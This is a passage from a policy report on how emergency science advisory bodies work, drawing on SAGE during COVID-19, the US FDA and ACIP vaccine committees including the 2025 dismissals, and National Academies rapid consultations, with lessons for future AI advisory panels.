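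SAGE's work is also easier to trace than that of most committees. In June 2022 the government set up the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett. Its hearings on political decisions made more than 7,000 documents public, including private diaries and WhatsApp messages, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. Hallett published her report on those decisions in November 2025.

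### A committee that exists only when needed

COBR, the committee of ministers and officials that handles national emergencies, normally activates SAGE. According to the UK Government's page on SAGE, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who chairs the group, can also call a "precautionary" meeting before COBR has acted. Patrick Vallance, the adviser in January 2020, used this power. SAGE first met on 22 January, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's document list includes minutes of a COBR meeting held two days later.

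The chief adviser also chooses the experts. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supplies the secretariat, keeps lists of specialists for different types of crisis. Under the guidelines, the search should start with members of existing advisory groups. The government has more than 70 of these groups, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

For COVID-19, Vallance drew up the first list of participants with the secretariat and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, who became SAGE's co-chair. They looked for people who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola and added experts in medicine, virology and behaviour (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). The participants then changed as the questions did, and more than 350 scientists contributed in all. An American agency, by contrast, may have to write a new justification before a committee can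 add one outsider to a subcommittee.

Choosing people this quickly made the group narrower. Vallance admitted a tendency to pick scientists who were already "known". Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the Inquiry that epidemiologists from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling group, and that this made its advice less robust. The behavioural scientists had no time to search widely for members, and only people who could leave their day jobs for long stretches could contribute much.

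### The groups behind SAGE

SAGE could start quickly largely because other groups already existed. The modelling group, SPI-M, is a standing committee that becomes an operational group, SPI-M-O, in an emergency. Under the UK Government's *SPI-M terms of reference* (2025), one of its jobs between emergencies is to maintain a network of academics who can form SPI-M-O. A second standing group, NERVTAG, advises the health department on new respiratory viruses. Under its protocol, it should have stood down in the emergency, when its expertise was most needed, but officials kept it running.

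The behavioural group, SPI-B, was not a standing group, so the government had to set it up again in February 2020. Its predecessor dated from the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, described the links between the modellers and the behavioural scientists as "non-existent initially". This mattered because lockdowns depend on people's willingness to stay at home. Hallett found the same separation in the 2022 mpox outbreak, even though the two groups had by then worked together for two years.

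Relationships with the rest of the UK were also weak. The first invitation for Wales went to its general science adviser, who did not attend because the job did not cover health. The Welsh health adviser had questioned this arrangement the previous August, but nobody from the Welsh Government observed a SAGE meeting until 11 February, 20 days after the first. Northern Ireland received no invitation to the first meeting.

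### January to March 2020

On 2 January, ProMED, a service that health workers use to warn of emerging diseases, reported a mystery viral illness in China, according to BBC News. SAGE first met on 22 January, and by 3 February SPI-M-O had written a statement, listed by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, on how possible interventions might delay a British outbreak. Twelve days from first meeting to written advice is very fast by the standards of the AI committees.

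The pace then dropped, and Hallett called February a "lost month" (RNZ, 2025). Medley told the Inquiry it was clear that month that the National Health Service (NHS) would be overwhelmed, and that civil servants would have known of the concern (BBC News, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*).

A book extract in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) offers one explanation. Officials had been criticized after the swine flu pandemic, when a projection of 65,000 deaths was followed by fewer than 300, by the author's count. The author suspects that this backlash made Whitty wary of overreacting, and that a "go-slow outlook" affected much of the thinking in January and February. If so, criticism for a false alarm may make advisers hesitate to raise another, even a decade later.

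The plans also assumed the wrong disease. A witness who otherwise praised the scientific advice told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the country had prepared for influenza and had to build many parts of its response from scratch. For some time nobody knew whether people without symptoms could pass the virus on. The country had no standing capacity for large-scale testing and contact tracing. Public Health England, the agency responsible, had a budget of £287 million in 2019/20, and the government later allocated £37 billion to NHS Test and Trace.

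With so few tests, the official figures stayed small, at 590 cases and 10 deaths around 12 March. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not picture how fast exponential growth would make such small numbers very large. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. On 23 March it ordered a lockdown.

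### Five days or three

Much of the argument about March 2020 concerns the epidemic's doubling time. If infections double every d days, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. SAGE first worked with a doubling time of about five days and later revised it to three. Over one week, infections grow by a factor of 2.6 if they double every five days and 5 if they double every three. Over four weeks, the factors are 48 and 645.

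Vallance told the Inquiry that SAGE had called for urgent, strict action from 16 March and that the government then took another week to act. The bloggers at julesandjames (2023) found no support for this in documents from the time. In a second post, they point out that SAGE's minutes date the three-day estimate to 23 March, the day of the lockdown. If the bloggers are right, the scientists changed their minds about a week later than Vallance remembered, and the government acted the same day.

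The minutes are not conclusive, because they were short statements of consensus that left out much of the discussion, and Vallance and Whitty also briefed the Prime Minister in person. The two could have pressed for stricter measures without the minutes showing it. But minutes usually do record a change in the central estimate, so the bloggers' case is fairly strong on the estimate, though weaker on the advice.

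The table gives the lags under each account, counting from the alert of 2 January.

| Advice | Notice lag | Advice lag | Uptake lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modellers' statement, 3 February | 20 days | 12 days | 42 days, to the voluntary measures of 16 March |
| Strict action, on Vallance's date of 16 March | 20 days | 54 days | 7 days, to the lockdown |
| Strict action, if SAGE reached it only on 23 March | 20 days | 61 days | None |

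The delay from the alert to the lockdown was 81 days in all three rows. In the first row, most of the time up to the voluntary measures was spent on deciding, while in the other two nearly all of it was spent on the science.

Scientists and ministers were each partly waiting for the other. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear "that such radical measures were politically acceptable". Ministers had not said what they would rule out, so the modellers guessed that they would refuse a lockdown. As a result, ministers had less evidence about lockdowns when they needed it. The written record attributes that delay to the scientists, but the government could have prevented a good part of it with a brief statement in February of what it would rule out.

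Autumn 2020 is a clearer test, because by then SAGE had better data and settled procedures. The Welsh Government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and began a two-week "firebreak" 18 days later, on 23 October. In England, the government imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, then began a second national lockdown on 5 November. These delays were due more to slow decisions than to slow science. The governments did better in 2021, when they postponed planned relaxations after the Delta variant appeared.

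### Who asked the questions

SAGE's agenda came mostly from the government. The COBR secretariat sent most of the requests, known as commissions, until May 2020, and a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office did so afterwards. The subgroups could also start work themselves, which meant they studied some questions that no official had thought to ask. Much of SPI-M-O's research began as its members' own analyses.

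Hallett criticises how the commissions worked. Some were too narrow. Vallance said officials asked questions "too granular for the evidence that was available", and requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Others were so vague that the behavioural scientists had to ask for clarification before they could start. Departments also skipped SAGE and approached its subgroups directly. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the group on how the virus spreads in buildings and other environments, recalled Cabinet Office requests with "almost impossible timescales".

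Whitty thought it would have helped to have an early central clearing house where senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests. The government set up something similar in summer 2020. From December 2020, the head of the Taskforce attended meetings of SAGE and SPI-M-O, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

SAGE heard almost nothing back from the government. Whitty and Vallance took care not to repeat private government discussions to its scientists, which protected them from political pressure. But James Rubin, who co-chaired the behavioural group, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Advisers who never learn what happened to their advice can't easily tell which parts were useful.

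The chair of Scotland's own advisory group estimated that the Scottish Government commissioned about 80% of the group's advice. The group also gave unrequested advice eight times, on topics from testing to risk communication. It too had trouble getting decision-makers' attention. The interim chief medical officer attended only 8 of its 40 meetings in 2020.

### Agreeing in two days

SAGE normally gave ministers a single agreed view. This practice followed Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response to swine flu, which recommended giving governments one rounded statement of the science. Medley estimated that reaching agreement delayed advice by two days at most.

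Two days is a short time for dozens of experts to agree, though infections that double every three days grow by 59% in that time. Hallett judged the delay worthwhile. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, gave the best argument for it, which was that a Prime Minister given a range of opinions would have asked the advisers which one to believe, and one person's view would have decided the matter.

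Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who took part in SPI-M-O, disagreed. He said that SAGE put too little emphasis on minority views, and that a single view steers policy along one route. Officials who sat in on meetings heard the whole debate, but ministers who read only the minutes did not. SAGE only occasionally marked its statements as high or low confidence, and Whitty conceded that it should have done so from the beginning. This would have taken a few minutes per meeting and met a good part of Woolhouse's objection.

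Edmunds called models "relatively crude tools", and Neil Ferguson of Imperial College said that very few of them try to predict how people will change their behaviour, because nobody understands it well enough. Many of the group's results were scenarios of what would happen under given assumptions, but ministers often took them for forecasts. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown. When the worst did not happen, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for making bad predictions, although the scenarios were not predictions.

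Some ministers found the basic ideas hard. In July 2020, four months after the doubling time had determined the decision to lock down, Vallance wrote that Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Johnson praised Vallance and Whitty for presenting the science in a useful way.

There was also no economic counterpart to SAGE. Officials discussed one in June 2020 but concluded that the Treasury already had the expertise. In October Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Ministers therefore received a carefully argued weekly statement about infections, but no comparable statement about the economic costs of imposing or not imposing a lockdown.

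### Secrecy and Independent SAGE

At first the public did not know who sat on SAGE or what it had advised. In the past, minutes were released only after a crisis was over, and the Cabinet Office, which controlled publication, worried about security and about ministers' need to consider options in private. Meanwhile ministers kept telling the public they were "following the science". Some version of the phrase came up at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020.

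Vallance pushed for publication, and it came in stages:

- 20 March: the first papers
- 4 May: the names of participants who agreed
- 29 May: the minutes of all meetings so far

The minutes of SAGE's first meeting reached the public after 128 days. After that, SAGE usually published its minutes within two weeks. Nothing in the record suggests that this openness slowed its advice, and the US security commission had a similar experience after a court opened its meetings.

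In spring 2020, David King, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, convened a rival group, Independent SAGE, to give its own advice on the pandemic in public. Susan Michie, a psychologist at University College London, said the initial secrecy around SAGE was the main reason for founding it. It became one of the most visible commentators on government policy. It could challenge SAGE's conclusions, but it could influence ministers only through public opinion, and its name probably made it harder for the public to know which scientists were advising the government.

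Publishing names exposed some advisers and their families to threats and violence. Whitty, whose role was public from the start, was assaulted in a London park in June 2021 and needed police protection for nine months. Van-Tam's family received threats that their throats would be cut. Devi Sridhar, who served on the Scottish group and received death threats, told the Inquiry, "I honestly do not know whether I would serve on such a group again." Whitty supports publishing advice by default but thinks governments should be more careful about publishing names.

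### Volunteers for two years

Most of the outside scientists received no pay for their SAGE work. The academics did it on top of their university jobs, and Noakes thought some officials had forgotten they had other jobs. Van-Tam, a salaried government adviser, described working 16-hour days, seven days a week, at the beginning. Research grants paid for part of the modelling at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, but for at most 18 months of an epidemic that lasted more than two years. The behavioural group had no staff to search and summarize the new research its advice depended on.

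SAGE had previously dealt with short emergencies, which can reasonably be staffed through goodwill. Over 25 months, relying on goodwill led to fewer people and worse work. Medley said the modellers coped by working longer days, which somewhat reduced their performance. The AI Council, by contrast, asked too little of its members.

### The Inquiry's verdict

GO-Science told the Inquiry in its closing submission that the advisory structure, in which it included the subgroups and the two senior advisers, was "sound and effective" (GO-Science, 2024). Hallett largely agreed, finding that SAGE had given high-quality advice at extreme pace and needed no fundamental change. Several things limited the effect of its advice, including the government's failure to state its objectives clearly. Hallett criticised the four governments of the UK most harshly, describing their response as repeatedly "too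 little, too late".

Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser, rejected this division of blame. BBC News reported on the day of publication that he said the scientists had been wrong on most of the big questions in early 2020. His claim has some support on the doubling time, but on NHS capacity it is hard to reconcile with Medley's evidence about February.

The most widely quoted finding is Hallett's statement that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025)). Those figures imply roughly 48,000 modelled deaths with the actual lockdown date and 25,000 with the earlier one. Hallett said "the evidence suggests" this, while the Inquiry's short summary uses the firmer wording that modelling "shows" it.

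The estimate came from Ferguson's team at Imperial College. Carl Heneghan, whom Johnson had consulted as a dissenting scientist in 2020, and Tom Jefferson argue that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). An UnHerd article (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. It also cites a study of many countries that found excess deaths were no lower where governments had locked down sooner.

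A rough check makes the estimate look more plausible than its critics suggest. If deaths were proportional to the number of infections when the lockdown began, a 48% cut means that infections grew about 1.9 times in the week from 16 to 23 March. They were therefore doubling about every seven days, rather than every three, presumably because people had already begun to stay at home. The study of timing is the better objection, but governments with the worst outbreaks had the strongest reason to act early, which makes comparisons between countries less reliable. The week probably mattered a great deal, but the figure of 23,000 is much less certain. Ferguson's own warning about behaviour applies to it, since nobody can observe what people would have done under an earlier order.

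### The government's reply

The government answered on 25 March 2026, four months after the report, and broadly agreed with its 19 recommendations. The UK Government (2026) accepted most of what concerned SAGE:

- GO-Science will refresh its register of experts during 2026 and "explore options" for open calls for applicants.
- It will review the terms and support for participants by 2027, including guidance on when to compensate universities and companies for their staff's time.
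- In a long crisis, a taskforce in the Cabinet Office will coordinate policy and data, as the Covid-19 Taskforce eventually did.
- Science advisers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will receive invitations from the start of an emergency.

The government's reply to Hallett is weakest on publication. Hallett wanted governments to publish scientific, economic and social advice routinely and early. Several sentences of the reply instead describe a website that tells households how to prepare for emergencies. GO-Science will try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but the government made no specific promise about economic advice and kept the right to withhold material whose release might cause harm.

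The government had a fair point about open calls. A very large register of experts would take too long to search in a crisis, and no register can cover an emergency that nobody expected, so the government also wants to keep a quick way of finding people outside it.

### From a virus to a technology

A government could copy much of SAGE's design for AI. One official could have the power to convene experts within days instead of waiting for a quarterly meeting. The experts could change with the question, so a panel on a model that breaks into company networks need not include the people who advised on AI and jobs. Standing technical groups could do the supporting analysis, as SPI-M did, and AISI's staff are the obvious candidates in Britain. The Inquiry's lessons about how to commission advice would largely apply too, since vague questions waste time whether they are about AI or a virus.

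If growth is steady, an AI panel has more time to reach agreement than SAGE had. An epidemic with a three-day doubling time doubles 2.3 times in a week. The time horizon of the leading models, which METR estimates doubles every 131 days, takes ten months to grow by the same factor. The two days SAGE took to reach agreement therefore correspond to nearly three months for an AI panel. But if a new model appears with an ability that no earlier one had, the panel has only as much time as the first attackers need.

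SAGE also had data and forecasting methods that an AI panel would lack. By the spring of 2020 it had daily counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. They were late and incomplete, but they all measured the same epidemic, and everyone agreed that more deaths were worse. The nearest equivalent for AI is AISI's test results. AISI gets these only when a company hands over a model, and they stop being informative once a model passes every task, as Mythos Preview did with the longest ones. Epidemiologists could also use models they had relied on for years to estimate from infections how many hospital beds would be needed, whereas there is no comparable method for estimating harm from an AI model's time horizon.

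It was also clear, at least at first, which department should lead on a pandemic. The health department had its own committee on respiratory viruses and a chief medical officer who advised the Prime Minister directly. A jump in AI ability could concern the departments for technology, employment, education and defence at once, and each could reasonably wait for another to call a meeting. The chief scientific adviser can call a precautionary SAGE for any of them, but the threshold has been high in practice. SAGE had still not been activated again when Research Professional News published *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies has not been activated since Covid*, although COBR had met about a heatwave that summer.

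Finally, SAGE relied on a sense of emergency that most of the country came to share. This is why 350 scientists worked for little or no pay, and why their employers let them. AI progress has no equivalent of the moment when hospitals are about to fill, and it doesn't end after two years. Volunteers might well set aside their other work for a month to assess one dangerous model, but they could not be expected to do so for every release. People employed for the purpose would have to do the continuous part of the work.

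## The US vaccine advisory committees during and after COVID-19

SAGE could move quickly partly because the British government assembles a new group for each emergency. Two American committees kept a similar pace in 2020, although both were standing bodies with fixed-term members and had to follow federal open-meeting rules. In June 2025 the health secretary dismissed all the members of one of these committees at once, and the government quickly rebuilt it.

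### One committee for approval, another for use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a vaccine in the United States, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then recommends who should get it. The Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee advises the FDA, and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the CDC.

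Members of both committees rotate. The roster in FDA's *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee 163rd Meeting* (2020) lists the chair's term as June 2019 to January 2022, and ACIP members normally serve four years. According to *History and Evolution of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, ACIP has met in public since the 1972 Act and has had a chair from outside the government since 1978. Medical societies send representatives, who can take new recommendations directly back to their members.

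The CDC can reject ACIP's advice, but several laws give that advice financial consequences. An official explained in CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Summary Report* (2020) that most private health plans had to cover any COVID-19 vaccine ACIP recommended, at no cost to the patient. The committee also helps decide which vaccines a federal programme provides for children. A change in its membership can therefore affect what families pay, which is not true of the AI committees.

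### Work before the vaccines existed

ACIP set up a COVID-19 vaccines work group in April 2020, within about seven weeks of the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic. *ACIP COVID-19 Vaccines Work Group* (Bell, 2020), a set of slides by the group's chair, lists 41 members, only four of them voting members of ACIP, and another 25 participants from the CDC. The other members included consultants on safety and ethics and people from medical societies and government agencies. The group's terms of reference included planning for a shortage of early doses and working out what data it would need.

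The full committee first discussed the group's work on 24 June. AAFP's *Coronavirus Remains Front and Center at June ACIP Meeting* describes this as one of the committee's three regular meetings a year. Waiting until then did little harm because the work group was already active. By late October, Bell reported, the group was meeting every week and ACIP had scheduled extra meetings.

The FDA's committee met on 22 October, before it had an application to review, to discuss how much evidence the agency should require before authorizing a vaccine. Members agreed that trials should follow participants for a median of at least two months, though many wanted longer, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes 161st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2020). Pfizer announced its first trial results 18 days later, so the members had set the minimum without knowing which manufacturer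 it would favour. Pfizer's application relied on a median of two months of follow-up, the committee's minimum.

The work group also prepared advice on who should get the first doses. *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Ethical Principles for Allocating Initial Supplies* (McClung, Chamberland and colleagues, 2020) describes the four principles that ACIP supported after about 25 work group meetings: maximize benefits and minimize harms, promote justice, reduce health inequities and be transparent. On 1 December ACIP put health care workers and residents of long-term care homes first. *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Interim Recommendation for Allocating Initial Supplies* (Dooling, McClung and colleagues, 2020) notes that this was before the FDA had finished its review. The two groups included about 24 million people, but planners expected enough doses for only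 about 20 million in the first weeks.

### Three days in December

| Step | Pfizer | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Company applies | 20 November | 30 November |
| FDA's committee votes | 10 December: 17 for, 4 against, 1 abstention | 17 December: 20 for, 0 against, 1 abstention |
| FDA authorizes the vaccine | 11 December | 18 December |
| ACIP recommends its use | 12 December | 19 December |

ACIP kept its timetable flexible. It called an emergency meeting for 11 and 13 December and reviewed the evidence on the first day. It planned to move the second day up to the morning of the 12th if the FDA authorized the vaccine by 10 a.m., and it did so.

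The FDA and CDC both gave less than the usual 15 days' notice of meetings. The FDA announced its Moderna meeting 14 days ahead and had to explain the short notice in *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020). ACIP's notice appeared on 9 December, two days before its meeting began. The CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP); Correction* (2020), the official notice of the changed dates, came out on 21 December, nine days after the meeting had ended. In one such notice, the CDC cited the "exceptional circumstances" of the pandemic. Anyone who wanted to watch had to keep checking the website, but the meetings were still public, with live video and time for comments.

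ACIP held nine public meetings on COVID-19 vaccines between June and 12 December 2020, and its work group met 27 times, according to Oliver, Gargano and colleagues (2020), in *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Interim Recommendation for Use of Pfizer-BioNTech*. ACIP normally holds three meetings a year, covering all vaccines. The higher rate lasted, and by mid-2024 ACIP had held 40 public meetings on COVID-19 vaccines, or about ten a year, according to *Use of COVID-19 Vaccines for Persons Aged ≥6 Months*. The FDA's committee held seven meetings in 11 months, from its 161st in October 2020 to its 167th in September 2021. FDA committees usually meet fewer than four times a year.

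The advice lag was 20 days from Pfizer's application, and the uptake lag was one day. There was no notice lag in the usual sense, because the work group had started about seven months before the application.

### Why it went so fast

Preparation probably mattered most. By December both committees had settled what evidence they needed and, roughly, how they would weigh it. Two years earlier, *Updated Framework for Development of Evidence-Based Recommendations* (Lee, Carr and colleagues, 2018) had described ACIP's standard method for turning evidence into recommendations. The members then only had to read one trial, with more than 43,000 participants, and check it against criteria they already knew.

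Staff reviewed the evidence before the committees met. FDA scientists ran their own analysis of Pfizer's data, and the work group reviewed the literature and graded the certainty of each finding. It rated the evidence as high certainty for preventing symptomatic illness but very low for preventing death, because so few people in the trial had died. NAIAC had two full-time staff and could not have asked for similar work.

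Some people also took part in the work of both committees. Amanda Cohn, ACIP's executive secretary, was a member of the FDA's committee. Doran Fink of the FDA belonged to ACIP's work group and presented at the FDA's meetings. Each committee could therefore follow the other's progress without waiting for its papers.

The FDA was waiting while its advisers voted on a single question, whether the benefits of the vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. Advice in this form is easy to use because an agency with an application pending and a yes from its advisers can act the next day, whereas a department that receives 24 recommended actions has to work out who is responsible for each.

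AI committees could agree in advance which test results would count as dangerous, much as the FDA's advisers agreed on two months of follow-up. Getting a decision based on those results would be harder, because AI companies mostly don't have to apply to anyone before they release a model. There is often no set date for considering the results and no official who must decide what to do about them.

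The FDA also brought in temporary voting members for the Pfizer meeting. They cast 14 of the 22 votes, going by the attendance list in FDA's *Summary Minutes 162nd Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021). Six of the committee's 13 regular members, including the chair, were absent, perhaps because vaccine experts often work on vaccine trials and then can't vote. The committee had five more members than in October, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Adds New Faces To Vaccines Adcomm*. The standing committee had become more like SAGE, with a permanent name and rules but members chosen for the question at hand.

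### What the speed cost

The narrow question hid some of the members' reasoning. BioCentury's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine endorsed at shambolic advisory committee meeting* (2020) criticized the poor management that had left the public with no explanation of the four votes against. The minutes suggest an explanation. Some members worried about how little data there was on 16- and 17-year-olds, but they could only accept or reject the whole age range. A week later the committee voted on Moderna's vaccine for people aged 18 and over, and FDA's *Summary Minutes 163rd Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021) records no votes against. A separate vote on 16- and 17-year-olds would have taken a few more minutes and given the FDA much more information.

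Advice on priority groups went less well, even with months of preparation. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* accepts ACIP's ethical principles but identifies four breakdowns in how the committee turned them into an order of priority. States were free to ignore that order and often did. *Public Perspectives on COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization* describes access to the vaccine as highly dependent on where a person lived. Advice on priority groups probably went less well because a trial can show whether a vaccine works but not whether a 70-year-old should get it before a bus driver. The committee's agreement in November to "promote justice" did not settle that question either.

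The broadest evidence on how the FDA uses such votes comes from its drug committees. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. They found that 88% of the agency's actions matched the votes and that the FDA convened the committees less often over time. The 88% is hard to interpret because the advice may persuade the agency, or members and officials may read the same data and mostly agree.

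### The booster votes of 2021

Officials departed from the advice most openly over booster doses. In August 2021 the Biden administration announced a plan to offer boosters from the week of 20 September, subject to review by the two agencies. Neither committee had yet voted on it. According to the FDA (2021) minutes, the agency's committee discussed Pfizer's application for a third dose on 17 September and voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over. It then unanimously supported them for people 65 or older or at high risk.

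The FDA authorized boosters for those groups and for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus. ACIP voted 9 to 6 against recommending boosters because of a person's job. Within hours, Rochelle Walensky, the CDC's director, recommended them for those workers anyway. In November the FDA extended boosters to all adults without convening its advisory committee.

Walensky was entitled to overrule the advisers, and their 9 to 6 vote against was not a strong objection. Anyone could see how the advisers had voted and which official had overruled them.

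### All 17 members

On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-time critic of vaccines, removed every member of ACIP. His department (HHS, 2025) argued that the public had lost trust in vaccine science and that a "clean sweep" would free the committee from conflicts of interest. It also objected that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Kennedy added, in an opinion piece quoted in *RFK Jr. Removes All Members of CDC Vaccine Advisory Committee*, that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine.

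The complaint about appointments is partly justified. If 17 members serve evenly staggered four-year terms, about four seats fall vacant each year, and a new administration can name a majority in a little over two years. With 13 appointments bunched into one year, it has to wait for most of a presidential term. Staggered terms keep any one administration from controlling the committee. The bunching weakened that protection, whatever the motive, but replacing all 17 members at once removes it altogether.

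The other reasons are weaker. Members did have ties to industry. At the December 2020 meeting, one declared a small holding of Pfizer stock and a small grant from the company, and two others were working on trials of COVID-19 vaccines. The committee's rules required members to declare such interests and restricted their votes. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* noted that the department did not detail any conflict among the members it was dismissing. The claim that the committee never opposed a vaccine is wrong, because in 2016 it voted against any use of the nasal spray flu vaccine in the coming season.

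Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, immediately called the dismissals a "coup", and the president of the American Medical Association warned that preventable diseases could return sooner, according to Epocrates' *RFK Jr. abruptly dismisses all members of CDC vaccine panel*.

### The new panel's advice

The department scheduled the new committee's first meeting for 25 June, 16 days after the dismissals. NAIAC first met 16 months after its founding statute.

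The committee's agenda changed as fast as its membership. At the June meeting the new chair announced a review of the childhood vaccine schedule, and the members voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. The department announced further members on 15 September. *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know* (Lee, 2025) reported that by the 19th the panel had recommended against the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in children under four and had postponed a vote on hepatitis B. In December it stopped recommending that every baby receive a hepatitis B dose at birth. The members announced in September cast their first votes within four days, whereas the Pfizer recommendation followed 27 work group meetings. *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* (KFF, 2025) discusses how changes like these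 can also alter what insurers must cover.

The department could change vaccine recommendations without a committee vote. It had already done so before the dismissals, when it cut back the advice on COVID-19 vaccines for children and pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child from 17 to 11, again without a committee vote.

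A new panel could offer the department its agreement. When Walensky overruled ACIP in 2021, doctors could see the disagreement on the public record. After June 2025 the committee and the department mostly agreed, but doctors could learn much less from their agreement because the department had just chosen every member. A minister who replaces a committee's members instead of abolishing it can keep its endorsement, along with its name, public meetings and sixty-year reputation.

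The FDA's committee was vulnerable to a milder form of this in 2020, because officials had picked the people who cast 14 of its 22 votes. But the regular members still took part and could have objected if the newcomers had been unqualified. Letting officials add experts for one question seems much safer than letting them remove every member, and it provides most of the speed.

### Rival advice and a court order

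Medical societies and states began to issue their own advice. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccines for children under two, against the CDC's position. In September California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to publish joint recommendations. American states decide which vaccines schools require, so their advice can take effect without the CDC, whereas Independent SAGE could only appeal to public opinion.

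The pediatricians' academy, APHA and other groups also sued, arguing that the department broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, when it changed the committee and the vaccine schedule. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported in March that a federal judge had sided with them for the time being and kept Kennedy's appointees from serving. The department has also given the committee a new charter, which critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* fear will make vaccines harder to get.

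The government appealed. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said the order was keeping ACIP from meeting because a court might also block any new appointments (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). By that account, the government was holding back from naming new members, although the judge had not forbidden the committee to meet. The order may not survive in its present form. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one appeals judge could not tell what authority it rested on.

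Meanwhile, the second half of the 2020 sequence, in which the CDC recommends a vaccine after the FDA clears it, has stopped working. In 2020, ACIP recommended Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine one day after the FDA authorized it. The FDA recently approved a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but Stobbe (2026) reported in September, in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, that the CDC's recommendations had stalled. On 10 November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quoted advice to use other sources to judge whether to believe the CDC.

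## Rapid consultations at the US National Academies

The health secretary could dismiss all 17 members of ACIP because the department appoints them. No government official appoints the experts who write for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private non-profit institution with a charter President Lincoln signed in 1863. Federal agencies pay for most of its work, so they still have considerable influence over which questions it studies. The Academies' two main kinds of written advice are *consensus studies*, which can take years, and *rapid expert consultations*, which take between a few days and a few months.

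### How the two products differ

A consensus study has four stages, according to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*:

1. Staff agree a written task, a budget and a duration with the sponsor. The Academies' governing board must approve all three, and it often asks for changes.
2. Staff collect suggestions for members and propose a list. Several levels of the institution check it, the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves it, and the public can comment on the names. The members discuss their biases and conflicts of interest at the first meeting, and only then can the committee become final.
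3. The committee hears evidence, mostly in public, and writes its report in private.
4. Outside experts comment anonymously on the draft. The committee answers the comments in writing, and one or two independent monitors decide whether the answers are good enough.

The sponsor cannot suggest changes to the text. The finished report represents the position of the Academies as a whole and usually includes recommendations.

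The front matter of the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines a rapid expert consultation as a text by a few specialists on one narrow topic that already has a body of evidence. The text gives only its authors' views and cannot contain policy recommendations. This saves the Academies the time it takes to recruit a balanced committee, invite comments on its members and get everyone to agree on what the government should do.

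Like all National Academies products, rapid consultations must be reviewed by outside experts, and one or two arbiters must be satisfied before release. Under the Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, authors may adapt a report to a fast-moving technology while writing it, but the Academies do not revise published reports, so a government that wants an update has to order a new one.

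### Letters to the White House in 2020

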